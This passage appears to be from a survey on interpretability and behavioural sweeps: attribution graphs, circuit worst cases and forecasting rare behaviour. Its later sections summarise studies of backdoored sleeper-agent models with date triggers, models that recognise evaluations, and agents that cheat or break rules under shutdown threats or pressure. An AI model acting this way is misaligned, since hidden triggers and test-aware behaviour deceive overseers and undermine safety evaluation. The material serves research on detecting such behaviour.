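For feature 349410, the top examples and the sweep may both be accurate. Only 11 activates the feature at the last position in the war sentence, but in timestamps and forum posts the feature is active before many other small numbers, so the finding that it is active only for 11 is limited to the war sentence.

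A feature's range can end where the model's rule still applies. In the original study, GPT-2's most probable ending was valid on every prompt, so other parts of the model must produce valid endings where feature 461858 is inactive. The selection also favoured features active near 11, because a feature active only around 1760 could not appear in a graph for 1711. Goodfire notes that combining scores from several prompts might produce a cleaner circuit.

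### Why the edge of a range is hard to see

Top-activating examples show a feature's strongest activations, so they miss the edge of its range, which lies among the weakest. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand. In a corpus of 100 million tokens, it is active on 100,000, and someone who reads the top 20 examples sees 0.02% of them.

If a feature's activation were 5 for start year 10 and fell by one for each year further away, it would be active from 6 to 14, the same range as feature 461858. Ranking passages by activation would put those about 1710 first and those about 1706 and 1714 last. Passages about 1715 would not appear in the ranking because the feature is inactive there.

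Reading examples from every level of activation would show the feature's weaker uses. But to find where the feature stops activating, a researcher also needs the closest inputs that don't activate it, which a list of active examples excludes.

An attribution graph has a similar limit, although it does show how far an active feature is from switching off. Goodfire's transcoder uses the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. If a feature's activation is 2, its total input could fall by 2 before the feature switches off. To convert that margin into years, the researcher has to know how much the input changes from one year to the next, which takes at least one more prompt.

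*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objects more broadly that a transcoder replaces part of the network with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to predict how the original network will behave on a different distribution. The paper's own method explains the weights directly, but the paper traces circuits by hand for only a few prompts.

### Gradients far from a cutoff

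Many attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much an output would change after a tiny change in an input or an internal value. Far from a cutoff, the output barely changes, so the gradient is close to zero. If the probability of "Yes" follows a logistic curve with steepness s, its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = s\,p\,(1-p)$$

The table shows the slope for s = 2.

| Distance past the midpoint | Probability of "Yes" | Slope |
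|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00009 |

Five units above the curve's midpoint, the slope is about 0.00009. A straight-line forecast from there gives a probability of about 0.999 ten units lower, but the actual value is about 0.00005. The gradient correctly describes the curve at that point but does not reveal the nearby cutoff.

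For this curve, measuring the logit gap instead of the probability solves the problem. The gap is twice the distance from the midpoint, so its slope is 2 everywhere, and following the tangent from any point leads to the boundary. But if the cutoff comes from a ReLU feature that switches on at some value, the feature's gradient is exactly zero below that value, even one step away.

A common remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients at several points between two inputs. This works only if the path crosses the cutoff and the points are close enough together. Suppose the path runs from 50 units below the midpoint to 50 units above it, with ten points spaced 10 units apart and the nearest two 5 units on either side of the midpoint. The slope is 0.00009 at those two points and practically zero at the others. The method would estimate a total change of about 0.002, when the actual change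 is almost 1.

A sweep avoids this problem because it compares outputs instead of slopes, so a cutoff between two long ranges shows up as different answers on either side.

### Can training data locate a boundary?

Training-data attribution scores the influence of training documents on one prompt's output at a time. A researcher could look for a boundary by repeating it at every point on a grid of input values and checking where the scores or the lists of influential documents change.

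Influence scores would tend to peak at a gradual boundary, but only because the model is least certain there. Influence functions multiply the gradient of the loss on the prompt by other terms. If a model chooses between two answers and gives its own answer probability p, that gradient contains the factor 1 − p. On the curve above, this factor is 0.5 at the midpoint and about 0.00005 five units away. A researcher can read the same uncertainty directly from the output probabilities with a tiny fraction of the computation.

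Changes in the list of documents are no more reliable. The 1711 prompt may depend most on documents that mention 1711, and the 1712 prompt on documents that mention 1712, so the list could change at every step while the rule stays the same. The list could also stay the same across a boundary, as it would for the invented model that learned wraparound addition from sums below 100.

The training data can still suggest where to look for a limit. If the largest number in the relevant documents is 99, then 100 is an obvious value to test. But a limit can also come from the format, as with the extra zeros in Shintani's experiments.

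### Comparing attribution with a sweep over deadlines

Attribution can find the right parts of a model and still miss a major change in its behaviour. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion weights, chooses between short-term and long-term options.

One study applied the same gradient-based attribution method to two kinds of prompts. Contrastive prompts offered a short-term and a long-term option without stating a deadline. Parametric prompts stated a time horizon (the date by which the outcome matters), ranging from seconds to centuries.

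For both kinds of prompts, the most important components were in the upper half of the model. Attention mattered most around layer 24, and MLPs in layers 31 to 35. To check this, the team swapped activations between 71 pairs of parametric prompts. The four largest effects came from attention layers 24 and 21 and MLP layers 35 and 31.

The choice depended mainly on a few attention heads when the prompt stated no horizon, but the late MLPs were much more involved when it did. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that these MLPs process the stated horizon rather than encode the preference itself. However, their attribution on contrastive prompts also found a weaker signal in the same MLPs, so the difference may be one of degree.

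None of this shows how the choice changes with the horizon, so the team ran a sweep of 960 prompts on each of 30 models. The prompts offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and most stated a horizon. With a horizon of one to five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time. The team presented the two options in both orders. The table shows how often three of the models chose the larger, later sum.

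| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen's choice unchanged after swapping the order | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

For horizons between one and five years, Qwen almost always picked whichever option came first. The attribution results didn't show this, and neither did the model's internal vectors, which ordered the horizons from short to long.

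A sweep that presented the sums in only one order would have missed it too. If the smaller sum always came first, Qwen would seem to follow the right rule, choosing the smaller sum for delays up to five years and the larger one from ten years. If the larger sum always came first, the boundary would appear between six months and one year. The apparent boundary therefore depends on the order of the sums in the template, which has nothing to do with time.

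The sweep also doesn't establish the team's conclusion that the Claude models follow a fixed rule, "under 10 years means short-term", regardless of whether the money will arrive in time. The larger sum arrives after ten years in every prompt, so a model that checks the arrival date would switch at the same point. The grid also has no values between five and ten years, so a cutoff at six years would produce the same results.

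The team's other evidence is that the order of the options influenced the smaller Claude models' choices at 20 and 50 years but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.7's. A better test would move the larger payment to 15 years and try every horizon from 5 to 20 years. The model's choice would switch at 15 years if it depends on the arrival date, but the switch would stay where it is if the model uses a fixed cutoff.

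Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used bisection to find how large a delayed payment must be for a model to wait for it. In one case, they told Qwen3-4B to answer as a person addicted to heroin and to explain its reasoning. It preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925. Both times it gave almost the same written reasoning, in favor of taking the $47, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed the change in its choice.

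The one-dollar gap is weak evidence of a sharp cutoff, though, because bisection always ends with two neighbouring amounts that get different answers. Testing every amount from $900 to $950 would show whether the model switches only once.

### Searching for the worst case

A circuit can match a model well on average and poorly on particular inputs. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases of three published circuits in small models:

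- The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small predicts a later year.
- The names circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" with "Mary".
- The docstring circuit, in a small model with only attention layers, predicts which parameter the description of a Python function will mention next.

For each task, they combined 1,000 normal prompts with 1,000 altered ones. The circuit's connections carried activations from the normal prompt, and the rest of the model received those from the altered one. They measured how far the circuit's output was from the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

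| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The names circuit often did worst when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A sweep over years or quantities would miss this, because the parameter that matters is the kind of object.

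The greater-than circuit was the most robust. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely ending matched the model's. Those cases combined a late start year, such as 94, with an altered prompt that had a very early one, such as 01. We would expect this if the model spreads its probability evenly over the valid endings. With a start year of 94, only five endings are valid, compared with 98 for a start year of 01, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is ln(98/5), or about 3.0. With a start year of 50 instead of 94, it would be only 0.7. Here the worst cases do suggest a parameter that a researcher can sweep, the start year.

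The test that produced these numbers mixed normal and altered prompts freely, whereas the original studies paired each normal prompt with a closely matched altered one. This harsher test probably accounts for part of the large average differences.

### How many random prompts are enough?

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many random prompts it takes to put an upper limit on a circuit's errors. Let $x_p$ be the true value below which a share p of the errors fall, such as the 95th percentile. Draw n independent prompts, sort their errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ as the estimate $\hat{x}_p$, where ε is a small safety margin. The probability that this estimate is high enough is

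$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \geq x_p) = F(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n, p) \;\geq\; 1 - e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution.

| Percentile | Margin ε | Confidence | Prompts needed (exact formula) | Prompts needed (simpler bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.04 | 95% | 59 | 937 |
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 | 14,979 |
| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 | 59,915 |
| 99.9th | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 31,236 | 13,815,511 |

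The first row is easy to check by hand. With 59 prompts and a margin of 0.04, the estimate is the largest error in the sample. It is too low only if all 59 prompts are among the 95% with the smallest errors, which happens with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. A smaller margin requires more prompts but gives an estimate closer to the true percentile.

The same formula applies to a model's own errors, so it can help a researcher choose between random prompts and a full sweep. Suppose the researcher draws 1,282 random sums from the 10,000 pairs of numbers up to 99. The formula then gives an upper limit on the 95th-percentile error, but as many as 500 pairs could have errors above that limit. If the model gets only one pair badly wrong, the sample has a 12% chance of including it. A full sweep always includes that pair but takes about eight times as many prompts.

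When many parameters vary, random sampling needs far fewer prompts than a full grid. The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so 1,282 prompts are enough even if the names, places, objects and wording all change at once. A full grid over ten parameters with ten values each would take 10 billion prompts. However, the limit applies only to the distribution that the researcher samples from. The test of the names circuit used only eight objects, so it provides no evidence about any others.

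A percentile can also be lower than the maximum, and finding the maximum depends on how hard someone searches. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant weight components whose removal would change a model's output. The KL divergence was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Sweeps can also make a difference look more important than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied how common the words in a prompt were and recorded which circuit an automated method found. In the main task, the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The rule is the same for common and rare words.

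They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a mixed control set. For each of these five conditions, they found three circuits in each of five Pythia models, 75 in all. The method starts with the whole model and removes connections that have little effect on the output.

At first the circuits looked specialised, but the differences were small. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and in four of the five models, circuits for rarer words were larger. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, where 1 means the circuits are identical.

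Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly in the condition they came from. The table shows by how many percentage points they raised accuracy.

| Pythia model | Same condition | Other conditions | Same number of random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
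| 70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| 160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| 410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| 1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

The supposedly specialised connections helped almost as much in the other conditions, and 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of three runs on the same condition. A model seems to have several routes that do the same job, and slight differences between prompts affect which ones the method keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

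To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after another. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the connections found for one rule did not help with the other. This makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, because the same procedure gave the opposite result when the mechanisms differed.

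The result doesn't rule out slight specialisation. An advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained for the condition that the connections came from. This advantage disappeared when the team disabled connections by setting them to zero, but doing so left the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare. The study also didn't look at features inside a component, so narrow features such as 461858 could still be specialised.

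Word frequency still made a difference. In all five models, the prediction settled later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61% to 72%).

The same caution applies when the response in a sweep is a circuit, a graph or a list of features. If the response changes between two values, the researcher should rerun the method several times at each value to measure the noise, then test the result from each value at the other.

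Even a failed transfer can be hard to interpret. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. Adding the missing connections, as in the table, is a better test than moving the whole circuit.

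### When each method works better

A sweep works best when a researcher already suspects that a parameter matters, can put its values in order and can test nearly all of them. Start years, birth dates and two-digit sums meet these conditions. A sweep is much weaker when the boundary depends on something the template keeps fixed, as with GPT-2's failure on "ended ... started" sentences. Each additional template requires running the whole sweep again, so the choice of templates usually limits the result more than the number of values.

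| What the researcher wants to know | Method to start with | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| At which value does the behaviour change? | Sweep of the output | Other templates, and values between the grid points |
| How did the model reach this answer? | Attribution graph | Whether suppressing the features changes the answer |
| In what other text is this feature active? | Top-activating examples | Weak activations and similar text where the feature is inactive |
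| Which training documents taught the rule? | Training-data attribution | Retraining without those documents |
| Does anything fail when many details vary? | Random prompts, then a search for worst cases | Whether the prompts cover realistic inputs |

Attribution graphs can also help researchers choose what to sweep. The graph for 36+59 pointed to the final digits and the approximate size of the numbers, both of which are easy to vary. Worst cases help when researchers don't yet know what to vary, as with the romantic objects in the names task.

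Used together, the methods can also answer questions that none of them can answer alone. In the greater-than task, the sweep located the upper edge of feature 461858 between 1714 and 1715. To find out whether that edge matters, a researcher could build graphs for both years, identify the features that replace feature 461858 at 1715, and suppress it at 1714. If GPT-2's predictions barely change, other features were already supporting the same predictions, and the edge is not a limit of the greater-than rule. If the predictions for 1714 get worse while those for 1715 stay accurate, the model relies on different features for the two years even though its answers follow the same rule.

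## Predicting safety behaviour outside the tested range

Suppose an assistant should refuse to help anyone under 18 buy alcohol. A developer tests it on users who give their age as 10, 12, 14 or 16, and it refuses each time. A single hidden cutoff can still make it comply with each of three kinds of untested prompt that the developer might expect it to refuse.

| Inference | Untested prompt | What it assumes | How it can fail |
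|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in between tested values | "I'm 13" | The response doesn't change and change back between neighbouring values | The model helps at 13 and refuses again at 14 |
| Extending past the last value | "I'm 17" | The rule continues beyond the grid | The model starts helping at 17 |
| Moving to a different kind of prompt | "It's June 2026 and I was born in December 2008" | The model works out the age and applies the same rule | The model subtracts the years, gets 18 and helps |

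Testing every age from 0 to 17 would cover every age a minor could state, so there would be no need to estimate behaviour between or beyond the tested ages. Dates and sums of money have no natural endpoint, so any grid over them leaves some values outside its range. Even a complete grid of stated ages doesn't cover users who give a birth date instead.

Predictions of safety behaviour can fail badly when applied to a different kind of prompt. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models' safety in text does not carry over to tool calls, which are actions such as sending an email or running a command. The share of safe tool calls also varied across three kinds of system prompt, from 74% to 95% for Claude and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2.

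### What the training examples support

One way to predict where a rule will stop is to ask which answers the training examples support. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give an exact answer for models that rely only on pattern matching. They study tasks with a hidden intermediate step, such as

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$$

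For example, let x₁ and x₂ be a person's first name and surname, and let x₃ be something with a legal minimum age. The function f₁ gives the person's country, and f₂ gives the minimum age for x₃ in that country. The model receives only the inputs and answers, not the country.

| Training example | Answer |
|---|---|
| Maria Lopez, buying beer | 18 |
| John Smith, buying beer | 18 |
| Maria Lopez, driving a car | 17 |

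Maria and John get the same answer about buying beer, so a model might treat their names as interchangeable and infer that John can drive at 17. This is right if both live in England. But if John lives in Spain, he can also buy beer at 18 but can't drive until 18, so the shared answer about beer is weak evidence that he and Maria live in the same country.

Chang and colleagues therefore count the evidence that two fragments of input are equivalent. They call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if the fragments share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in all of them. The k-coverage of a dataset is the set of inputs that can be reached from a training example by repeatedly replacing fragments with functionally k-equivalent ones. The coverage boundary separates these inputs from the rest, where pattern matching has no basis for an answer.

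To test this, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on tasks with 50 possible tokens. They chose the functions at random so that the models could not rely on arithmetic or other regularities. With 10,000 training examples, accuracy outside the coverage boundary stayed at about 2%, which is chance, however long the models trained. Inside the boundary, examples with many shared contexts (high k) improved quickly, while those with few improved only after extensive training.

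The models had more trouble when one input affected the answer in two ways. For instance, a country might determine both the legal age and how to read the birth date 04/05/2008. In these tasks, the models did not form a single internal representation of the intermediate step. Training them to write out that step reduced the amount of data they needed, but did not solve the problem unless they saw nearly all the combinations.

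In this account, a model can substitute one age for another only if the training data shows them behaving alike, regardless of their numerical order. A value in the middle of a tested range, such as 13 between 12 and 14, can therefore be outside the coverage boundary.

A commercial model may still work beyond the boundary, because real tasks have regularities that the experiment removed on purpose. A model that has learned to subtract dates, for example, can handle pairs of dates it has never seen. Calculating coverage also requires the complete training data and inputs of fixed length, so it cannot be done for ordinary conversations.

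### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

A model's internals may help predict how it will behave on new kinds of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one.

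| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Valid | Valid | Training |
| `(()` | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| `))((` | Valid | Invalid | Final test only |

The models had one to three layers and differed in their settings, their random starting weights and the order of their training data. All of them scored at least 99% on new strings of the kinds used in training. On 1,000 strings for which the counting and nesting rules give different answers, some models followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule.

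The team then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention on familiar strings. The depth at any position is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones, and a properly nested string never has a negative depth. Some attention heads separated positions with negative depth from other positions. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the unseen strings. None of the one-layer models had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

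This is a real prediction about unseen inputs, but the experiment also revealed several ways in which such predictions can go wrong.

Some one-layer models followed a third rule on the unseen strings, accepting any string that began with an opening parenthesis. This rule would have mislabelled half of the invalid familiar strings, but these models labelled almost all of them correctly. Their answers on familiar strings showed no sign of the rule, and the team found it only by testing the models on unseen strings.

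Of the attention heads that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23% did not track it on unseen ones. Li and colleagues also replaced all the attention patterns with uniform attention. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average but had large effects on unseen strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered.

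In models with one common type of depth-tracking head, forcing attention to be uniform even made the models follow the nesting rule more closely. These heads therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule but didn't cause it to. However, the test disabled all heads at once, so it can't establish what any one of them does.

This method is hard to use for safety mainly because it relies on comparing hundreds of models. A developer usually has one large model and can't train 270 versions to learn which internal patterns go with which rule. The team also knew both candidate rules in advance, whereas a developer may not know what a refusal rule is competing with.

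### High accuracy without the rule

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. Only one copy's training data included the schema, which describes the database's tables and columns. The rule is to use the names in the schema. In one example, a database table called "backup" has a column called "website", and the user asks to "Pull up url from safekeeping copy". The right query is "SELECT website FROM backup".

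| Training | Schema in the test prompt | Table and column names right | Whole query right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without schemas | No | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| Without schemas | Yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |
| With schemas | No | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| With schemas | Yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |

In the first row, a model without any access to the schema gets nearly 94% of the names right on new requests. It can't be following the rule, so it must have memorised patterns that evidently recur in the test requests, such as "url" usually standing for "website".

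Habibi and colleagues then checked the models' internals on 100 pairs of prompts that differed by one word in the schema. To pass, a model had to change its preference between two names when the word changed. Restoring the original internal vector at one layer also had to undo most of that change, and restoring it at the same layer had to have this effect across many pairs. The model trained with schemas passed on 76% of the pairs and the memorising model on 59%.

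That gap should be larger if the checks really detect the rule, because the second model had never seen a schema in training. Habibi and colleagues point out that it is wider than the gap in name accuracy, which was about five percentage points. But the gap in whole-query accuracy was 22 points, so a stricter ordinary score separated the models at least as well. A behavioural test that renames the column and checks whether the query changes with it would be simpler than either.

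The same problem could arise with safety rules. Suppose an assistant must apply the minimum age in each operator's system prompt, and nearly all operators choose 18. A model that ignores the system prompt and always uses 18 would do well on tests with new operators. A researcher could detect this by varying the stated minimum from 13 to 21 and checking whether the model's cutoff changes to match, as in the test of legal ages for buying beer.

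### Sweeps as tests of a stated rule

A sweep is most useful for prediction when it tests a rule stated beforehand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may choose grammatical gender based on a person's profession or on direct evidence of their gender. Repeated experiments can support both explanations, so the test has to include inputs for which they predict different outputs, as with plain and wraparound addition.

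Some 2026 evaluations come close to this design. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asks models whether to act when a computed score determines the right answer. In 19 of 21 models, the rate of "Yes" answers jumped significantly between scores of −1 and 0, where the correct answer changes to "Yes". The rate was flat on either side, and no model said "Yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. This supports extending the result slightly past the last tested value.

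A cutoff in the right place doesn't guarantee the right behaviour on either side. For the median model, the rate of "Yes" answers stayed near one half even when acting would help. In nine models the rate never reached one half, so the cutoff estimated from their fitted curves fell outside the range of the data. Reporting only the location of the cutoff would hide this.

Other models follow a stated rule poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models a threshold and the probability that their answer was correct. They should have answered when the probability was above the threshold and abstained otherwise. When the threshold rose by 0.40, the probability at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models switched from abstaining to answering rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and in Tulu 3 it fell.

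The Tulu 3 models followed the threshold much more closely in an abstract version of the task with no actual question. The study's measure of how far decisions followed the threshold was 0.30 to 0.51 in that version, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when the prompt included a question and the model's answer. A researcher who swept only the abstract version would have overestimated how well the models follow the rule in practice.

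*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) varies the cost of a query that agents can make before a decision, and records how often they make the query and how often they choose an unsafe action. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Nemotron-3 Ultra's query rate fell from 48.9% when queries were free to 20.0% at a cost of 0.30, then rose to 24.4% at 0.40. The last figure comes from three runs of 15 episodes with a standard deviation of almost ten points, so the small rise may be noise.

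### Behaviour that depends on the date

Dates are the clearest case in which a hidden cutoff matters for safety. After release, a model will encounter dates later than any in its ordinary tests. If it had learned a rule that takes effect at a future date, tests using present-day dates would not detect it.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The behaviour in those two years is consistent with a rule that applies from 2024 on and with one that applies only in 2024, so predicting what such a model does in 2030 requires a sweep over later years.

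*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) used news instead of a stated year as the trigger. The models changed their behaviour when given headlines from after their training data ended. Classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could tell past events from future ones with about 90% accuracy. Further training on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed the behaviour from the fairly small models in the study, although it worked less well on simpler triggers.

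These experiments show that a model can learn a date rule and, in some cases, keep it through safety training, but not that models pick up such rules by accident.

Later work suggests that the training data is less useful for guessing which dates to test. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's villainous Terminator. It had inferred both the trigger and the behaviour, neither of which was in the training examples. A sweep from 2020 to 2030 would have missed this, as would a search of the training examples for the trigger.

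It is also unclear which date a model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* compares the current year given in a model's answers with the one implied by its grammar. To find the implied year, the study ran the prompt "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and looked for the first year for which present or future verbs were more probable than past ones. For 13 models without instruction training, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of their training data.

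The study then gave a small OLMo 2 model system prompts stating the current year, one for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. After training with such prompts, the model named the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time. The year at which it switched from past to present or future verbs matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. For example, when the system prompt gave the year as 2041, the model said it was 2041 but switched verbs at 2024.

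| What the hidden rule might depend on | Would changing the year in the system prompt reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The year stated in the prompt | Yes, if the grid includes the right year |
| News from after the training data | Probably not, without the news itself |
| The year implied by the model's grammar | Probably not, since that year hardly moves |

The study did not test models with hidden behaviour, so this table is an inference from its results. It suggests that a date sweep should vary the surrounding news and documents as well as the stated year.

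For a rule that depends on news, the researcher also has to know when the training data ends. Pęzik and colleagues note that the release date is a firm upper limit on that date for open models, but is less reliable for models available only through a developer's service. A sensible grid would start well before the developer's stated cutoff and continue past the release date.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) points out that earlier tests of pretended knowledge cutoffs gave each question a single date. It instead varies the cutoff in steps, from zero to nine years before each event, for events from the 13th century to the 21st. A similar grid that also includes dates after the model's release could test for hidden behaviour.

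### Parameters nobody thought to vary

Someone has to choose which parameter to vary in each of these sweeps, and they may leave out the one that matters. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models a record of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next action in 100 scenarios. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. Adding one sentence to the system prompt, a request to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour, raised the rate of unsafe choices to between 91% and 98%. Sweeping over ages or dates under the neutral prompt would not have suggested this.

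Parameters that seem important may also matter less than others. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether agents break rules to complete a task. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful or indispensable had a stronger effect than raising the stakes or telling the agent that its existence was at risk. Violations were rare and concentrated in certain conditions, so a test that varied only the wording of the threat could easily miss most of them.

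Combining conditions can also hide an effect. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models under two kinds of pressure, with a plan to analyse them together. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the rate under a threat of shutdown was 67%. Combining the two conditions therefore diluted the effect of failure and criticism. The researchers analysed them separately only after seeing the results, so the finding needs a fresh test.

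Adding every plausible parameter to a dense grid quickly becomes impractical. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) uses 76 configurations per scenario in one part of its evaluation, even though nearly every factor has only two settings, such as whether the prompt mentions verification. Running each configuration on all 366 dates of a leap year would take 27,816 prompts per scenario, before repeats.

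Ordinary tests also look like tests, and a sweep rarely varies this condition. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into evaluations and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. But hundreds of prompts that differ only in a birth date would be easy to recognise as a test, so a model that does behave differently would show only its test behaviour throughout the sweep.

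### Certificates for circuits

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a result stays the same under any change of a stated kind and size. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides one for the circuits that researchers extract from a set of examples. Its method works with any procedure for finding circuits.

1. Delete each example from the set at random with probability p.
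2. Find a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times, 1,000 in their experiments.
4. Keep a component only if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the circuits, with enough statistical confidence.

The resulting circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the ratio is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering 59 changes with the same τ requires deleting about 99% of the examples each time, which works only if the original set is large.

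On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, the certificate produced a simpler explanation but not a more accurate one. The certified circuit contained 1% of the model's connections, the ordinary circuit contained 4%, and both were 100% accurate. On off-distribution prompts, the certified circuit needed even fewer connections, and both circuits again scored 100%.

The method's largest gains were on images, but these are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94%, ordinary circuits 60% and the full model 7%. Anani and colleagues found a separate circuit for each class and tested it on images of that class. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, so a high score alone doesn't show that a circuit recognises its class.

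The guarantee's main limitation for predicting behaviour is that it covers changes in the set of examples, not changes in the model's input. A perfectly stable circuit can therefore still fail on a new template, as GPT-2's greater-than circuit does on "ended ... started" sentences. Anani and colleagues mention other recent work that certifies circuits against changes in the input, but only small changes in small image models.

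*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a different guarantee, a limit on how likely a model is to give a harmful response. This limit applies to one prompt at a time, and extending it to a range of prompts is future work. For example, a limit for a prompt that gives the user's age as 16 would not apply to the same prompt with the age changed to 17.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

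Statistical forecasts don't require anyone to guess the right parameter. They use a sample of prompts to estimate how often a behaviour will occur in a much larger number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the small probability p that a model complies with each test prompt and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

They found that, among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies −ln p by about the same factor. The table below gives an invented example, in which the first two rows represent measurements and the others are calculated from them.

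| Number of prompts | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

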